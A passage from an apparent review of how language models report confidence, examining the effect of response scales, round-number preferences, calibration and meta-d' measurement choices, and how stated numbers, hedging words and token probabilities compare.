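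The models spread their replies more widely on the shorter scale. On MMLU, the entropy of GPT-5.2's replies was 1.48 bits on the 0–100 scale, equivalent to an even choice among about three numbers. On the 0–20 scale, which has only about a fifth as many points, it was 2.85 bits, equivalent to an even choice among about seven. LLaMA-4-Maverick's entropy rose from 1.95 to 3.02 bits. These figures don't depend on a cutoff between high and low confidence, so they are good evidence that the scale affects how models report confidence. They don't show that the extra variety is informative, because scattering the replies at random would also raise the entropy.

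### Where the cut falls

The evidence that it is informative comes mainly from meta-d'. The cutoffs at 0.9 and 0.95 fall in different places on different scales. The table shows which replies count as high and the lowest judgment that would count as high if a model always gave the nearest permitted reply.

| Scale | High with a cut at 0.9 | Lowest judgment | High with a cut at 0.95 | Lowest judgment |
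|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0–5 | 5 | 0.90 | 5 | 0.90 |
| 0–10 | 10 | 0.95 | 10 | 0.95 |
| 0–20 | 19, 20 | 0.925 | 20 | 0.975 |
| 0–50 | 46 to 50 | 0.91 | 48 to 50 | 0.95 |
| 0–100 | 91 to 100 | 0.905 | 96 to 100 | 0.955 |

With a cut at 0.9, only values above 0.9 count as high. A judgment of 0.93 therefore counts as high on the 0–20 scale, where it rounds to 19 (0.95), but as low on the 0–10 scale, where it rounds to 9 (0.9). The choice of cut also matters within a single scale. On the 0–100 scale, 42% of GPT-5.2's replies are 95, which counts as high with one cut and low with the other.

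None of this should affect meta-d' if the two curves have equal width, because a stricter cut then lowers H and F together. Real confidence scores don't always meet this condition. Cacioli (2026), in *Do LLMs Know What They Know?*, plotted z(H) against z(F) for the token confidence of four small open models. Equal widths would give a line with a slope of 1, but the slopes ranged from 0.78 to 1.18. With a slope of 0.78, a looser cut that raises F from 20% to 40% lowers the simplest measure of sensitivity, z(H) − z(F), by 0.13. That drop is larger than the gain in meta-d' from changing the scale from 0–100 to 0–20 in any of the six models, which was between 0.03 and 0.12. Cacioli did not study written confidence, so the calculation shows only how large such an effect could be.

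Most replies on the 0–100 scale are multiples of 5, so a cut at 0.9 in practice puts 95 and 100 in the high group, which match 19 and 20 on the 0–20 scale. The cut therefore explains the poor results of 0–5 and 0–10 better than it explains the lead of 0–20 over 0–100. The temperature and prompt checks can't test this explanation, because they only compare 0–20 with 0–100 and don't change the cut.

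### Problems with the measure itself

Computing d' requires a decision between two alternatives, like true and false in the example above. MMLU questions have four options, and GSM8K answers can be any number. Cacioli argues that meta-d' is not well defined for open-ended questions. If a researcher applies it to them anyway, treating right and wrong answers as the two alternatives, d' and meta-d' both come from the same table of correctness against confidence, so their ratio is close to 1 by construction. Cacioli used the ratio in earlier versions of the study and withdrew it for this reason.

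Dai and Wang print the same formula for d' and meta-d'. Using that formula for both on the same data would always give a ratio of 1, but their ratios run from 0.40 to 0.97, so they must have calculated d' differently from the printed formula.

Dividing each reported meta-d' by its ratio (meta-d'/d') gives the d' that was used. For LLaMA-4-Maverick, d' is 1.81 on the 0–5 scale and 2.01 on the 0–100 scale, although d' should depend on the task answers and the model's accuracy hardly changed. LLaMA-4-Scout's meta-d' was almost the same on the 0–100 scale (1.52) and the 0–20 scale (1.55), but its ratio rose from 0.76 on 0–100 to 0.83 on 0–20. If d' had stayed at 2.0, the ratio would have risen only to 0.78, so most of Scout's apparent gain comes from a smaller d'.

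AUROC would avoid these difficulties because it needs no cutoff and no first decision between two alternatives. Dai and Wang report it only for the 0–100 scale, so their tables don't show whether it would rank the scales in the same order. The AUROC values they report are also inconsistent with their other results. The accuracy figures for each test imply that Gemini 3.1 Pro gave a confidence of 100 to about 71% of its right answers and 59% of its wrong ones. Even if its lower scores separated the remaining right and wrong answers perfectly, its AUROC would be 0.62, but the reported value is 0.79. For Qwen3-30B, the highest possible value is about 0.69 and the reported value is 0.74. Rounding in the tables is too small to explain either gap.

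The same figures also cast doubt on the printed meta-d' of 1.42. With a cut at 0.95, almost the only Gemini reply that counts as high is 100, which gives a meta-d' of about 0.6. A cut at 0.9 might give a higher meta-d', but it could not fix the problem with the AUROC.

Cacioli's replacement for the efficiency ratio is

I(correct; confidence) / H(correct),

where H(correct) is the uncertainty, in bits, about whether an answer is right, and I(correct; confidence) is the part of it that the confidence score removes. In Cacioli's study the token confidence of the four models removed between 15% and 30% of this uncertainty on a trivia test. On Dai and Wang's figures, knowing whether Gemini wrote 100 or something lower removes about 1%, though the exact lower scores could add to that. The measure ranked Cacioli's four models in the same order as AUROC did, so for comparing scales either would probably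 do.

### Calibration error when replies pile up

Calibration error is also lower on the 0–20 scale. This measure doesn't depend on the cutoff of 0.9 or 0.95, though it does vary with the choice of bins, more so when most replies are one of three numbers.

With ten bins of equal width, one boundary falls at exactly 0.9, the confidence that LLaMA-4-Maverick states most often. Suppose a model gives 50 answers with a confidence of 0.90, of which 48 are right, and 50 with a confidence of 1.00, of which 49 are right. If the program that calculates ECE puts 0.90 in the top bin, that bin has a mean confidence of 0.95 and an accuracy of 0.97, so ECE is 0.02. If it puts 0.90 in the bin below, the errors in the two groups no longer partly cancel, and ECE doubles to 0.5 × 0.06 + 0.5 × 0.02 = 0.04, even though the model's answers are the same.

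With twenty bins, there are boundaries at both 0.90 and 0.95. Dividing a bin in two can raise ECE but never lower it, because errors in opposite directions cancel within one bin but may end up in separate bins after the split. Going from ten bins to twenty on MMLU raised GPT-5.2's ECE on the 0–100 scale from 0.082 to 0.102, and LLaMA-4-Maverick's from 0.115 to 0.145. The 0–20 scale still had the lowest ECE with ten, fifteen or twenty bins, but all the bins were of equal width.

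When Dai and Wang used ten bins with equal numbers of answers instead, the advantage of the 0–20 scale almost disappeared.

| MMLU | ECE, equal width | ECE, equal numbers |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2, 0–20 | 0.054 | 0.048 |
| GPT-5.2, 0–100 | 0.082 | 0.051 |
| LLaMA-4-Maverick, 0–20 | 0.082 | 0.075 |
| LLaMA-4-Maverick, 0–100 | 0.115 | 0.078 |

The difference between the scales shrinks from 0.028 to 0.003 for GPT-5.2, and from 0.033 to 0.003 for LLaMA-4-Maverick. Bins with equal numbers of answers group the rare low scores together, so their errors can cancel. But the program may also have to divide identical scores among bins arbitrarily. If 42% of the replies are 95, for example, those replies fill more than four of the ten bins.

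Neither method is clearly right for data like these. Yang and colleagues also report a smoothed version of calibration error, which replaces the bins with a weighted average over neighbouring scores. When a model uses only a few numbers, listing how often it was right at each one may be simplest.

The case for the 0–20 scale is therefore weaker than the consistent pattern across six models suggests. Models clearly vary their replies more on it than on 0–100, but it is still unknown whether those replies better separate right answers from wrong ones. Someone with the raw data could find out by calculating AUROC for each scale.

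### Raising the lower end

Changing the ends of the scale had larger effects. With the upper end fixed at 100, raising the lower end from 0 to 20 barely changed the six models' mean efficiency ratio (0.77 to 0.76), but the ratio fell to 0.68 on 40–100 and 0.58 on 60–100. Mean calibration error rose from 0.13 on 0–100 to 0.20 on 60–100. The number of points can't be the reason, because 60–100 has 41 points and the models did well with both 21 and 51.

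The cut also affects this comparison. A reply of 95 has a normalized score of 0.95 on the 0–100 scale but 0.875 on the 60–100 scale. With a cut at 0.9, if a model kept writing 95, those replies would move from the high group to the low one. But this is unlikely to explain the whole decline. GPT-5.2's meta-d' fell by 0.46. Even with the most extreme slope in Cacioli's data, a shift in the cut would have to change F from about 15% to 85% to produce a drop that large.

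Dai and Wang conclude that the models' replies clustered near the top of the new range instead of spreading over it. Their figures support the stronger conclusion that raising the lower end of the scale pushed GPT-5.2's replies closer together. On the 0–100 scale, the middle 90% of its replies covered 12.4 points. If the model had written the same numbers on the new scale, those replies would have covered 31% of the 40-point range. The middle 90% actually covered 7.2% of it, or about three points.

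This resembles the experiment on television viewing, in which people took the range of a scale as a sign of what was normal. A scale that starts at 60 may suggest to a model that high confidence is usual. Dai and Wang didn't test this explanation. A test could tell the model, before it answers, how often it is right on such questions. If the range affects answers by suggesting what level of confidence is usual, this information should weaken the effect.

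### Irregular end points

Dai and Wang also tested whether models would still favour round numbers on scales with irregular end points. On a scale from 0 to 73, 71–83% of replies were still multiples of 5, compared with 89–97% on a scale from 0 to 100. The efficiency ratio fell by 0.06–0.09. Scales of similar width, from 14 to 86 and from 7 to 79, gave almost the same results, so the exact position of the end points seems to matter little.

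On a scale from 3 to 38, the efficiency ratio was between 0.40 and 0.72, about as low as on the 60–100 scale. Between 58% and 68% of the replies were multiples of 5, and 8.6% of GPT-5.2's replies, 18.3% of Gemini 3.1 Pro's and 21.2% of Qwen3-30B's were outside the permitted range. On the narrower 0–20 scale, no model gave more than 0.8% of its replies outside the range, so a narrow range alone doesn't explain these errors. Models apparently find a scale easier to follow when it starts at 0 and ends at a familiar number.

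Dai and Wang appear to exclude out-of-range replies from the analysis. If so, the results for Qwen3-30B on this scale omit more than a fifth of its answers, and the omitted answers may well differ from the rest.

They also count a reply as out of range only if it misses the scale by more than 5% of the scale's width. On a scale from 0 to 73, a reply of 75 is not a violation. On a scale from 0 to 97, the margin is 4.85 points, so a reply of 100 passes. Violation rates on that scale were between 0.4% and 1.2%, but they exclude replies of 100. We therefore can't tell from them how often Gemini 3.1 Pro and Qwen3-30B still replied 100, their most common reply on the usual scale.

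The 0–97 scale was meant as a close comparison with 0–100. The efficiency ratio was 0.02 lower on the 0–97 scale in all six models, and Dai and Wang infer that the number 100 is a particularly strong anchor for confidence. The cut between low and high confidence could also explain the difference. With a cut at 0.9, a reply of 90 counts as low on the 0–100 scale, where it equals exactly 0.90, but as high on the 0–97 scale, where it equals 0.93. The same happens to a reply of 95 with a cut at 0.95. Whichever cut produced the printed figures, the most common reply of two of the six models would have moved from low to high even if the models had written the same number on both scales.

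## Why do models favour round numbers?

Models round in other tasks too. In *One Size Fits None* (2026), a study of investment advice, 89–100% of the percentages that models allocated to investments were multiples of 5, although only about a fifth of whole numbers are. There are several possible explanations, and more than one could be true. Round numbers are common in the text that models learn from. The way a model splits numbers into tokens might favour some numbers. Models may have picked up people's habit of using round numbers for rough estimates. Or the preference may come from instruction tuning, the later training that turns a base model, which only continues text, into an assistant that follows requests.

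### The probabilities behind the replies

Dai and Wang examined the probabilities that two open models gave to confidence numbers on MMLU questions. On the 0–100 scale, multiples of five made up 92.4% of the total probability of the five most likely tokens for LLaMA-4-Maverick and 94.1% for Qwen3-235B. On the 0–20 scale, they made up 67.3% and 69.8%. These figures correlated strongly with the share of multiples of five in the written replies (0.93 and 0.91). A strong correlation is almost guaranteed because the replies come from these same probabilities, so it can't show where the preference comes from.

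The figures also leave out the less likely numbers. At a temperature of 1, where replies follow the model's full probabilities, LLaMA-4-Maverick wrote multiples of five 81% of the time on the 0–100 scale and 49% of the time on the 0–20 scale, which is still about twice what random choice would give.

Dai and Wang attribute the drop to the shorter scale having fewer common round numbers, but it has fewer numbers of every kind. Multiples of five make up 21 of the 101 points on the 0–100 scale and 5 of the 21 points on the 0–20 scale, so their share rises slightly, from 21% to 24%. The precision lost by rounding changes much more, because a step of five covers 5% of the longer scale and 25% of the shorter one. A model that is 90% sure can answer with a multiple of five on the longer scale, but the equivalent of 90 on the shorter scale is 18, and the nearest multiples of five, 15 and 20, represent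 75% and 100%.

Dai and Wang's other scales provide a rough check.

| Scale | Multiples of five among the points | Step of five, as share of range | Multiples of five in replies, GPT-5.2 | Multiples of five in replies, LLaMA-4-Maverick |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0–100 | 21% | 5% | 94% | 89% |
| 0–73 | 20% | 7% | 77% | 71% |
| 3–38 | 19% | 14% | 58% | 59% |
| 0–20 (MMLU only) | 24% | 25% | 61% | 57% |

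Multiples of five make up nearly the same share of the points on each scale, but their share of the replies falls by about a third. The loss of precision from rounding can't be the whole reason, because the replies change a lot between 0–100 and 0–73, where a step of five is only a slightly larger part of the range. The unusual upper limit probably matters there, since a model that works out 95% of 73 gets about 69, which isn't round. Either way, the models partly adapt their numbers to the scale, which a fixed habit of writing common numbers would not produce.

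Models don't adapt completely to a change of scale. On MMLU, 41% of GPT-5.2's replies on the 0–100 scale were 95, which corresponds to 19 on the 0–20 scale. If the model had simply converted its replies, at most 59% of those on the 0–20 scale would have been multiples of five, and fewer if it ever wrote 90 or 85. In fact, 61% were. The model therefore still seems to favour round numbers, unless the shorter scale changed its underlying judgments.

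Jhang (2026), in *Multi-Estimate Elicitation Does Not Uniformly Debias Language Model Judgments*, found that smaller response scales sharply reduced how often models' answers matched a number given in the question, but the answers moved further from the correct probability. The result is similarly ambiguous, and Jhang leaves open whether the models copied less or the new scale merely made the number harder to reach.

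### How models split numbers

Newer Llama models have a separate token for every number of one to three digits, while Qwen models write each digit as its own token, according to *Value-Aware Numerical Representations for Transformer Language Models* (2026). So 93 and 95 each take one token in these Llama models and two in Qwen. Both families favour round numbers even though neither system makes 95 easier to write than 93.

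The number of tokens doesn't predict which numbers models favour either. *Categorical Perception in Large Language Model Hidden States* (2026) lists 100 as one token for Llama 3 and three for Qwen. But Qwen3-30B most often reports a confidence of 100, while both LLaMA-4 models prefer 90. Tokenization fits the evidence worst of the possible explanations.

Dai and Wang's measurement is complicated by the fact that Qwen3-235B writes numbers one digit at a time. It writes 95 as a 9 followed by a 5, so the first token alone doesn't show whether the number will be a multiple of five. Dai and Wang describe reading the probabilities at a single step and don't explain how they combined the digits, so their figures for LLaMA-4-Maverick are easier to interpret than those for Qwen3-235B.

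### How common a number is

Models handle common numbers differently from rarer ones. In *Embers of Autoregression* (2023), GPT-4 counted the items in a list much more accurately when the right answer was a common number such as 100 than when it was a rarer one such as 83. *Language Model Probabilities are Not Calibrated in Numeric Contexts* (2024) used questions such as one about drawing from 50 blue marbles and 84 red ones. For almost all models, calibration correlated with the difference in how often the two numbers appear in a large text collection. But frequency doesn't affect every numerical error. In *Tokenization counts* (2024), when models could miss a sum by one, they chose the most common of the three candidate tokens about a third of the time, as chance would predict.

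In *Anthropomimetic Uncertainty*, Ulmer, Lorson and colleagues (2025) compared the confidence percentages that commercial models reported with the percentages in several text collections. The rank correlations (Kendall's tau) were positive but mostly weak, from 0.06 to 0.47. The researchers don't know whether the models were trained on those texts.

Overall frequency also fails to explain why models mostly report confidence of 90 or more, since small numbers are more common in text than large ones. The same problem arises with single digits, because small digits are more common too. Benford's law, which describes many collections of real-world figures, gives the share of numbers that begin with the digit d as log₁₀(1 + 1/d), or 30% for 1 and under 5% for 9. Shao, Lu and Yang (2025), in *Benford's Curse*, found that digits in the training text of OLMo 2, an open model, follow this pattern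 closely. They then gave six open models arithmetic problems whose correct answers used all ten digits equally often. The models overused small digits, and the first wrong digit in an incorrect answer was even more likely to be small.

Shao and colleagues traced much of this to neurons, individual units in the network, that make a particular digit more likely. The more common a digit was in the training text, the more strongly the neurons tended to raise its likelihood (correlation 0.95). The researchers switched off the 0.01% of neurons that most raised the likelihood of the digit 1, but only while the model was writing digits. All four models then wrote 1 less often on all four reported tasks. For Mistral-7B, the share of 1s among the digits in answers about roots fell from 21.6% to 10.7%, while for Gemma2-9B on linear equations the share hardly changed. Accuracy rose or fell by less than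 1.5 percentage points.

The experiment shows that these neurons help produce the extra 1s, but not that the training text gave them this role. Shao and colleagues acknowledge that showing this would require changing the text and training again. A bias toward 1 also can't explain why models write 90 and 95. If frequency explains those numbers, it must be their frequency in a particular context, such as between "I'm" and "percent sure". Ulmer and colleagues found that the numbers in such phrases vary by type of text, with 100 especially common in newspapers and 50 in books and Reddit comments.

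### Choosing a number at random

When models choose a number freely, instruction tuning makes them avoid round ones. In *3, 7, 14, 17, 42*, Ansari (2026) compared 15 open base models with their tuned versions by asking for a random whole number and calculating the probability of each possible answer. With a range of 1 to 100, base models gave multiples of 10 below 100 a median of 0.92 times the probability they would have if all numbers were equally likely, while tuned models gave them almost none. For the other multiples of five, the ratio was 1.10 in base models and 0.16 in tuned ones. Tuned models also almost never chose 100. The most likely choice was most often 42.

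If common numbers were simply easier to write, base models should have favoured round ones here, but they barely did. However, the prompt for base models included two worked examples with the answers 4 and 9, which may have steered them away from round numbers. The tuned models' prompt had no such examples, so examples can't explain why those models avoided round numbers almost entirely.

The two studies don't test both tasks on the same model, because none of Ansari's models has more than 8 billion parameters and the six main models in Dai and Wang's study are all larger. Still, both studies include tuned Qwen3 models, which favour round numbers in one task and avoid them in the other. The preference therefore depends on the request, which a learned convention can explain but a general attraction to common numbers can't. A round number is natural as a rough estimate but looks too neat to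 be random. Ansari suggests that tuning data may contain people's habits of choosing numbers, but could not test this because the data aren't public. The psychological account that Ansari compares with the models predicts that people avoid end points and even numbers, but it doesn't cover round ones.

Convention can explain both results after the fact, but that explanation still needs tests that could prove it wrong. One test would be to ask the same model for an estimate, a confidence score and a random number on the same scale, changing only the stated purpose of the number.

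Huang and Liu (2026), in *When Every Choice Is Correct*, studied how a model makes such a choice. They asked Qwen3-4B for a number from 1 to 30 and increased the activity of one neuron just before the answer, which changed the reply from 17 to 15. Both numbers start with the token 1, and the researchers stopped increasing the neuron's activity before the model processed that token, so the effect reached the second digit through information the model had stored earlier. In a model that writes one digit at a time, the last digit therefore depends partly on what happened before the first, and a preference for 95 need not be a habit of ending numbers in 5.

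Huang and Liu picked this prompt because it was the only one of 18 in which such a change had altered the most likely answer. The probabilities of 17 and 15 were already fairly close in this prompt, at 60% and 40%, and much further apart in the others. But in a separate test with a range of 1 to 40, switching the neuron off raised the share of replies that were 17 from 2% to 77% on newly worded prompts. Switching off any of 100 randomly chosen neurons raised the probability of 17 by at most 0.003. Like the digit study, this experiment identifies a part of the network that affects the choice, but not the training that created the preference.

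### Round numbers as approximations

In conversation, people usually take "90" as approximate and "92" as exact. Ulmer and colleagues note that speakers can say 50 when the true figure is 52, but saying 52 when they mean roughly 50 can mislead. On this view, a model that reports 90 might be following a sensible convention, because 92 would suggest more precision than its estimate has.

However, models don't seem to interpret numbers by that convention. In *Non-literal Understanding of Number Words by Language Models*, Tsvilodub, Gandhi and colleagues (2025) gave three models short dialogues in which someone states a price, such as $50 or $51 for a kettle, and asked how likely various actual prices were. People slightly favoured the exact reading when the number was not round. The models showed a large effect in the opposite direction, favouring the exact reading when the number was round.

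The models in that study are now old, but newer ones also tend to read prices literally. In *CogGym* (2026), people told that a laptop cost "$51" gave that exact price a probability of 19%. Gemini gave it 100% every time and GPT-5.2 about 80% on average. Opus gave it 90–95% in half its runs and rated every price equally in the rest. Since $51 is not round and is an implausible price for a laptop, this result is better evidence of literal reading in general than of how models treat rounding.

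The evidence on reading counts against the idea that models round to signal an approximation, but models could still copy the numbers people write without learning what those numbers convey. Imitation doesn't fully fit the evidence either, because many survey respondents give finer answers near 0 and 100, whereas models' confidence reports are nearly all multiples of five even though most are near 100.

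Models round less in some contexts. When the models in *One Size Fits None* had to search the web before giving investment advice, the share of multiples of five fell from 89–97% to 63–69% for the GPT-5.4 family, though only from 100% to 96% for GPT-4o. People with exact figures in front of them might also round less, but the models may simply have copied percentages from the pages they found.

### What instruction tuning adds

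Tuning raises stated confidence. In *Are You Sure You're Sure?* (2026), a Llama model's average confidence on easy science questions rose from 49.2% before tuning to 90.4% after it, while accuracy stayed at 82.2%. *When Linguistic and Internal Confidence Diverge in Large Language Models* (2026) also found that tuned models' reports bunch near the top of the scale and vary less than base models' reports. One likely reason is that tuning rewards sounding sure. Ulmer and colleagues cite work in which reward models, which score answers during tuning, gave hedged statements negative scores.

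This explains why the numbers are high but not why they are round. Only three of the eleven whole numbers from 90 to 100 are multiples of five, so a model that spread its replies evenly over that range would give one about 27% of the time. To find out whether tuning also causes the rounding, researchers could compare how often base and tuned versions of the same model report multiples of five as their confidence. That can be difficult, because a base model may not report its confidence. In early checks for *Verbal Confidence Saturation in 3-9B Open-Weight Instruction-Tuned LLMs* (2026), the base model gave no confidence score when prompted to continue a text.

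Frequency in context is even harder to separate from a learned convention, because people's conventions make some numbers common in statements of confidence. Researchers could train two otherwise identical models, one on ordinary text and one on text in which 93 replaces 95 wherever someone says how sure they are. If the second model reported 93, it would be copying the numbers common in that context. If it still reported 95, it would be applying a general rounding convention learned from other uses of numbers, such as prices and distances.

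## Do numbers, words and token probabilities give the same confidence?

Suppose a model answers "Berthe Morisot" when asked who painted a picture. Asked how sure it is, it writes "very likely" to one prompt and 90 to another, and a researcher reads off a token confidence of 0.6. These reports don't contradict each other, because each is a probability of something different.

| Reading | Value | What it is a probability of |
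|---|---|---|
| Token probability, answer of one token | 0.6 | The model writes this token next, after this prompt |
| Token probabilities averaged over a longer answer | 0.6 | No single event; the whole string has a lower probability |
| Written number, 90 | 0.9 | The answer is correct, if the number is taken literally |
| "Very likely", by human ratings | 0.85 | What people on average understand by the phrase |
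| "Very likely", by the model's record | 0.62 | An answer with this phrase is correct, on one particular test |

A longer answer has one probability per token, and researchers often combine them with a geometric mean so that long answers don't automatically score lower. If the tokens of the painter's name have probabilities of 0.9, 0.8 and 0.3, the mean is (0.9 × 0.8 × 0.3)^(1/3) = 0.6, but the model writes the whole name only 22% of the time. The other 78% includes wrong painters and correct answers worded differently, such as "Morisot" and "It was Berthe Morisot".

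A stated confidence of 90 also has a token probability. If the model assigns a probability of 0.5 to 90, 0.3 to 80 and 0.2 to 95, the weighted average is 88. This average can differ between answers that all received a 90. *Evaluation Pitfalls and Sparsity Limitations in LLM-based Confidence Estimates for Classification* (2026) found that weighting the written digits this way worked better than the plain number for choosing which answers to reject.

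The 0.85 for "very likely" comes from human ratings that Duan, Liu and colleagues (2026) pooled in *"very likely" Means "uncertain"?*. The 0.62 is invented, like the other figures in the example. A reader will take "very likely" to mean about 0.85, but should believe 0.62.

Even a reliable token probability can differ from the probability of the event the token names. A model that always answers "heads" when asked to predict a fair coin toss gives that token a probability near 1, though the coin lands heads half the time. For this reason, Toney and Wails caution in *Certain but not Probable?* that token probabilities may be a poor guide in questions about chance.

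### The prompt behind a token probability

Studies that ask whether verbalized or token confidence is better have reached different conclusions. Kim and Kang (2026), in *Same Answer, Different Confidence*, show that the result depends heavily on which prompt precedes the answer when token confidence is calculated. Five open models with 7 to 9 billion parameters answered short questions from four datasets and stated the probability that each answer was right. Kim and Kang kept the answer, the stated probability and the correctness label fixed, and calculated the answer's token confidence twice, once after the bare question and once after the full prompt that had produced it.

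| Mean of 20 pairings of model and dataset | AUROC | ECE |
|---|---|---|
| Stated probability | 0.702 | 0.433 |
| Token confidence after the bare question | 0.568 | 0.309 |
| Token confidence after the full prompt | 0.757 | 0.308 |

Stated confidence separates right from wrong answers better than token confidence does after the bare question, but worse after the full prompt. The AUROC gap between the two methods changed by an average size of 0.189 between prompts, which is larger than the average gap after the bare question (0.145). For ECE, the average change (0.287) was slightly smaller than the average gap (0.304). By either measure, the better method changed in 8 of the 20 pairings, counting only those where the confidence intervals excluded a tie under both prompts.

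The two ECE values for token confidence are nearly equal, but the errors mostly run in opposite directions. Average token confidence was 0.149 after the bare question, below accuracy in 18 of the 20 pairings, and 0.732 after the full prompt, above accuracy in all 20.

The instruction to give only a short guess, rather than the request for a confidence score, caused most of the change in the AUROC gap. Adding that instruction moved the gap from 0.153 in favour of stated confidence to 0.019 in favour of token confidence, and the full confidence prompt moved it further only to 0.055. This is probably because a chat model often answers a bare question with a full sentence, which makes any short answer improbable, whether right or wrong. Results from multiple-choice questions fit this explanation, since even the bare prompt there asked for a single letter, and the prompt never changed which method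 had the higher AUROC.

Other choices affected the ECE gap less. Requiring an exact match to the reference answer changed it by 0.181 after the bare question but by only 0.005 after the full prompt. Using the first token's probability instead of the geometric mean changed it by 0.054 to 0.060, and estimating calibration error differently changed it by at most 0.027.

A developer who wants a model to withhold doubtful answers should read token confidence after the prompt that produced the answer, because that is the prompt in use. Other evidence also favours token confidence when it is read this way. In *Reported Confidence in LLMs Tracks Commitment More Than Correctness*, Kumaran (2026) tested four models on multiple-choice questions without letting them reason first. Token confidence had an AUROC between 0.62 and 0.80, compared with 0.53 to 0.65 for confidence stated in ten worded classes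 and 0.51 to 0.68 for confidence stated as a number from 0 to 100.

### What stated confidence responds to

*When Linguistic and Internal Confidence Diverge in Large Language Models* found that stated confidence and token confidence were only weakly correlated from question to question, with an average correlation of 0.135 across 30 open models. This is partly because both scores cluster near the top of their range, which leaves little variation to correlate. But when the researchers put criticism, approval or an irrelevant remark before the question, stated confidence rose and its correlation with token confidence fell.

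The wording of an answer also affects how much confidence models report in it. Kim and Kang gave models an answer and asked only for the probability that it was right. On trivia questions, models gave the dataset's standard form of a correct answer 0.114 more confidence than another accepted form. Across all four datasets, they gave a correct answer only 0.056 more than a plausible wrong one. The standard form was much closer to how the models themselves answer, so they may be rating how familiar the wording is.

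Kumaran offers another account, in which stated confidence mainly reflects whether the model will stand by its answer. After collecting confidence scores, Kumaran asked the models in a separate request whether to show the answer to a user or abstain. Stated confidence predicted this decision better than it predicted correctness, by a median of 0.13 in AUROC for the worded classes and 0.20 for the numbers. For token confidence, the difference was 0.02. On this account, the 90 in the example is better evidence of whether the model would show "Berthe Morisot" to a user than of whether Morisot painted the picture. However, both requests show the model its earlier answer and ask for an assessment, so the replies might agree partly because the tasks are similar.

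*How do LLMs Compute Verbal Confidence* (2026) reports that intervening inside a model at the position from which it produces its answer did not affect the confidence it later stated. Activity after the answer did affect it, which suggests that the model assesses the finished answer separately.

### From "impossible" to "certain"

Words add another step, because someone has to turn them into numbers. In *How Unlikely Is "Unlikely"?*, Petridis, Pelechrinis and Obradovic (2026) asked 19 models to give a number from 0 to 100 for each of eleven expressions, ten times per expression. They compared the replies with averages from 20 older studies of people.

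On average, the models ranked the expressions in the same order as people do. They almost always placed "impossible", "even chance" and "certain" at or near 0, 50 and 100. They gave most of the other expressions somewhat higher numbers than people do. The largest difference was for "possible", which models put at about 51 and people at about 37. People also disagree with each other about this word, with some placing it near 0 and others near 50.

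Models' averages for opposite words are also more symmetric. People's averages for "likely" and "unlikely" add up to 85, while the models' add up to about 96. For "probable" and "improbable", the sums are 84 for people and 91 for models.

These questions presented the expressions without a statement for them to describe. According to Petridis and colleagues, *Perceptions of Linguistic Uncertainty by Language Models and Humans* (2024) found that models give the same expression a higher number when they believe the statement it describes. The effect was much smaller in people.

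Asking for an explanation made most models' replies more consistent, but increased the differences between models. It also caused some strange errors. GPT-5.4-nano once reversed the scale and gave "impossible" a 90, and gpt-oss-20b once gave "almost certain" a 1 because it had estimated how likely the prompt's text was to occur in ordinary writing.

Petridis and colleagues then tested the mapping in reverse. They gave each model a number, asked for a matching word or phrase, and then asked in a new request what number that phrase represents. If a model turns 72 into "likely" and "likely" into 75, its error is 3. A model that uses only k different values has an average error of at least 25/k, or 2.8 points if k is 9. A model that always replies 50 has an average error of 25.

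| Model | Average error, in points |
|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 4.5 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 6.0 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 6.6 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 15.0 |
| Gemma 4 8B | 20.7 |
| GPT-5.4-nano | 26.8 |
| Mistral-7B | 27.0 |

The mapping therefore holds in the larger models but not in several small ones. Four of the 19 models did worse than a constant reply of 50, and Mistral-7B's replies were statistically indistinguishable from random pairings of its own inputs and outputs. Each model received only 30 starting numbers, so small differences between models mean little. A low error also doesn't show that a model chooses hedging phrases this way when it answers a real question.

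### How often a hedged answer is right

Liu, Zong and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting Epistemic Markers in Confidence Estimation*, assigned each phrase a confidence value based on how often the answers it accompanied were correct, regardless of what the phrase means to people. On one dataset of yes-or-no questions, GPT-4o used "fairly certain" 31 times and was right 20 times, so the phrase's value was 65%. They calculated these values for seven models on seven datasets.

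When Liu and colleagues applied the phrase values to new questions from the same dataset, the average calibration error was 8 percentage points, compared with 17 for the models' numerical confidence. The comparison favours the phrases, because the researchers had fitted the phrase values to the data but left the numbers unadjusted. When they applied the phrase values to other datasets, the error rose to 18 points.

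The phrases' ranking by accuracy changed as well. The rank correlation between datasets averaged 0.21, so a phrase that marked a model's most accurate answers on one test often didn't on another. A phrase's accuracy also tended to follow the model's overall accuracy on the dataset, so "fairly certain" comes with more wrong answers on a hard test. A reader who doesn't know how hard the questions are can't correct for that.

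Duan and colleagues also fitted values to phrases, choosing the values that best predicted whether answers were right. For GPT-4o on science questions, they list 0 for "likely", 0.355 for "very likely" and 0.677 for "almost certain". These figures probably aren't estimates of accuracy. The lowest of the eleven is exactly 0, the highest is exactly 1, and all are multiples of 1/31 to within rounding, as we would expect if a narrow range of values had been stretched to fill the scale from 0 to 1. We can conclude from the list that GPT-4o's "very likely" was a weaker sign of a correct answer than its "almost certain", but not that 35.5% of its "very likely" answers were right.

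In *Can Large Language Models Express Uncertainty Like Human?*, Tao, Yeh and colleagues (2025) collected human ratings of how confident whole hedged sentences sound, such as "I'm pretty sure Ken Noda was 20", and trained a small model to predict the average rating. Its typical error was about 7 points out of 100, compared with about 14 for GPT-5 when asked directly. However, Tao and colleagues discarded ratings far from the average for each confidence level, so the data understate how much readers disagree.

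They then used the small model to score hedges in answers to SimpleQA, a set of hard factual questions.

| AUROC on SimpleQA | Hedges, plain question | Hedges, told to hedge if unsure | Stated number |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 0.50 | 0.53 | 0.72 |
| GPT-5-mini | 0.76 | 0.81 | 0.81 |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 0.55 | 0.71 | 0.64 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 0.62 | 0.82 | 0.49 |

Whether words or numbers convey uncertainty better depends on the model and the prompt. GPT-5 did much better with numbers, while Claude Sonnet 4 did much better with words, but only when the prompt told it to hedge. Part of Claude's gain from that prompt may come from refusals, because Tao and colleagues count a refusal as zero confidence. A prompt that leads a model to decline questions it would get wrong therefore raises AUROC even if the model's hedges are no more informative.

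### Ten worded classes in place of a number

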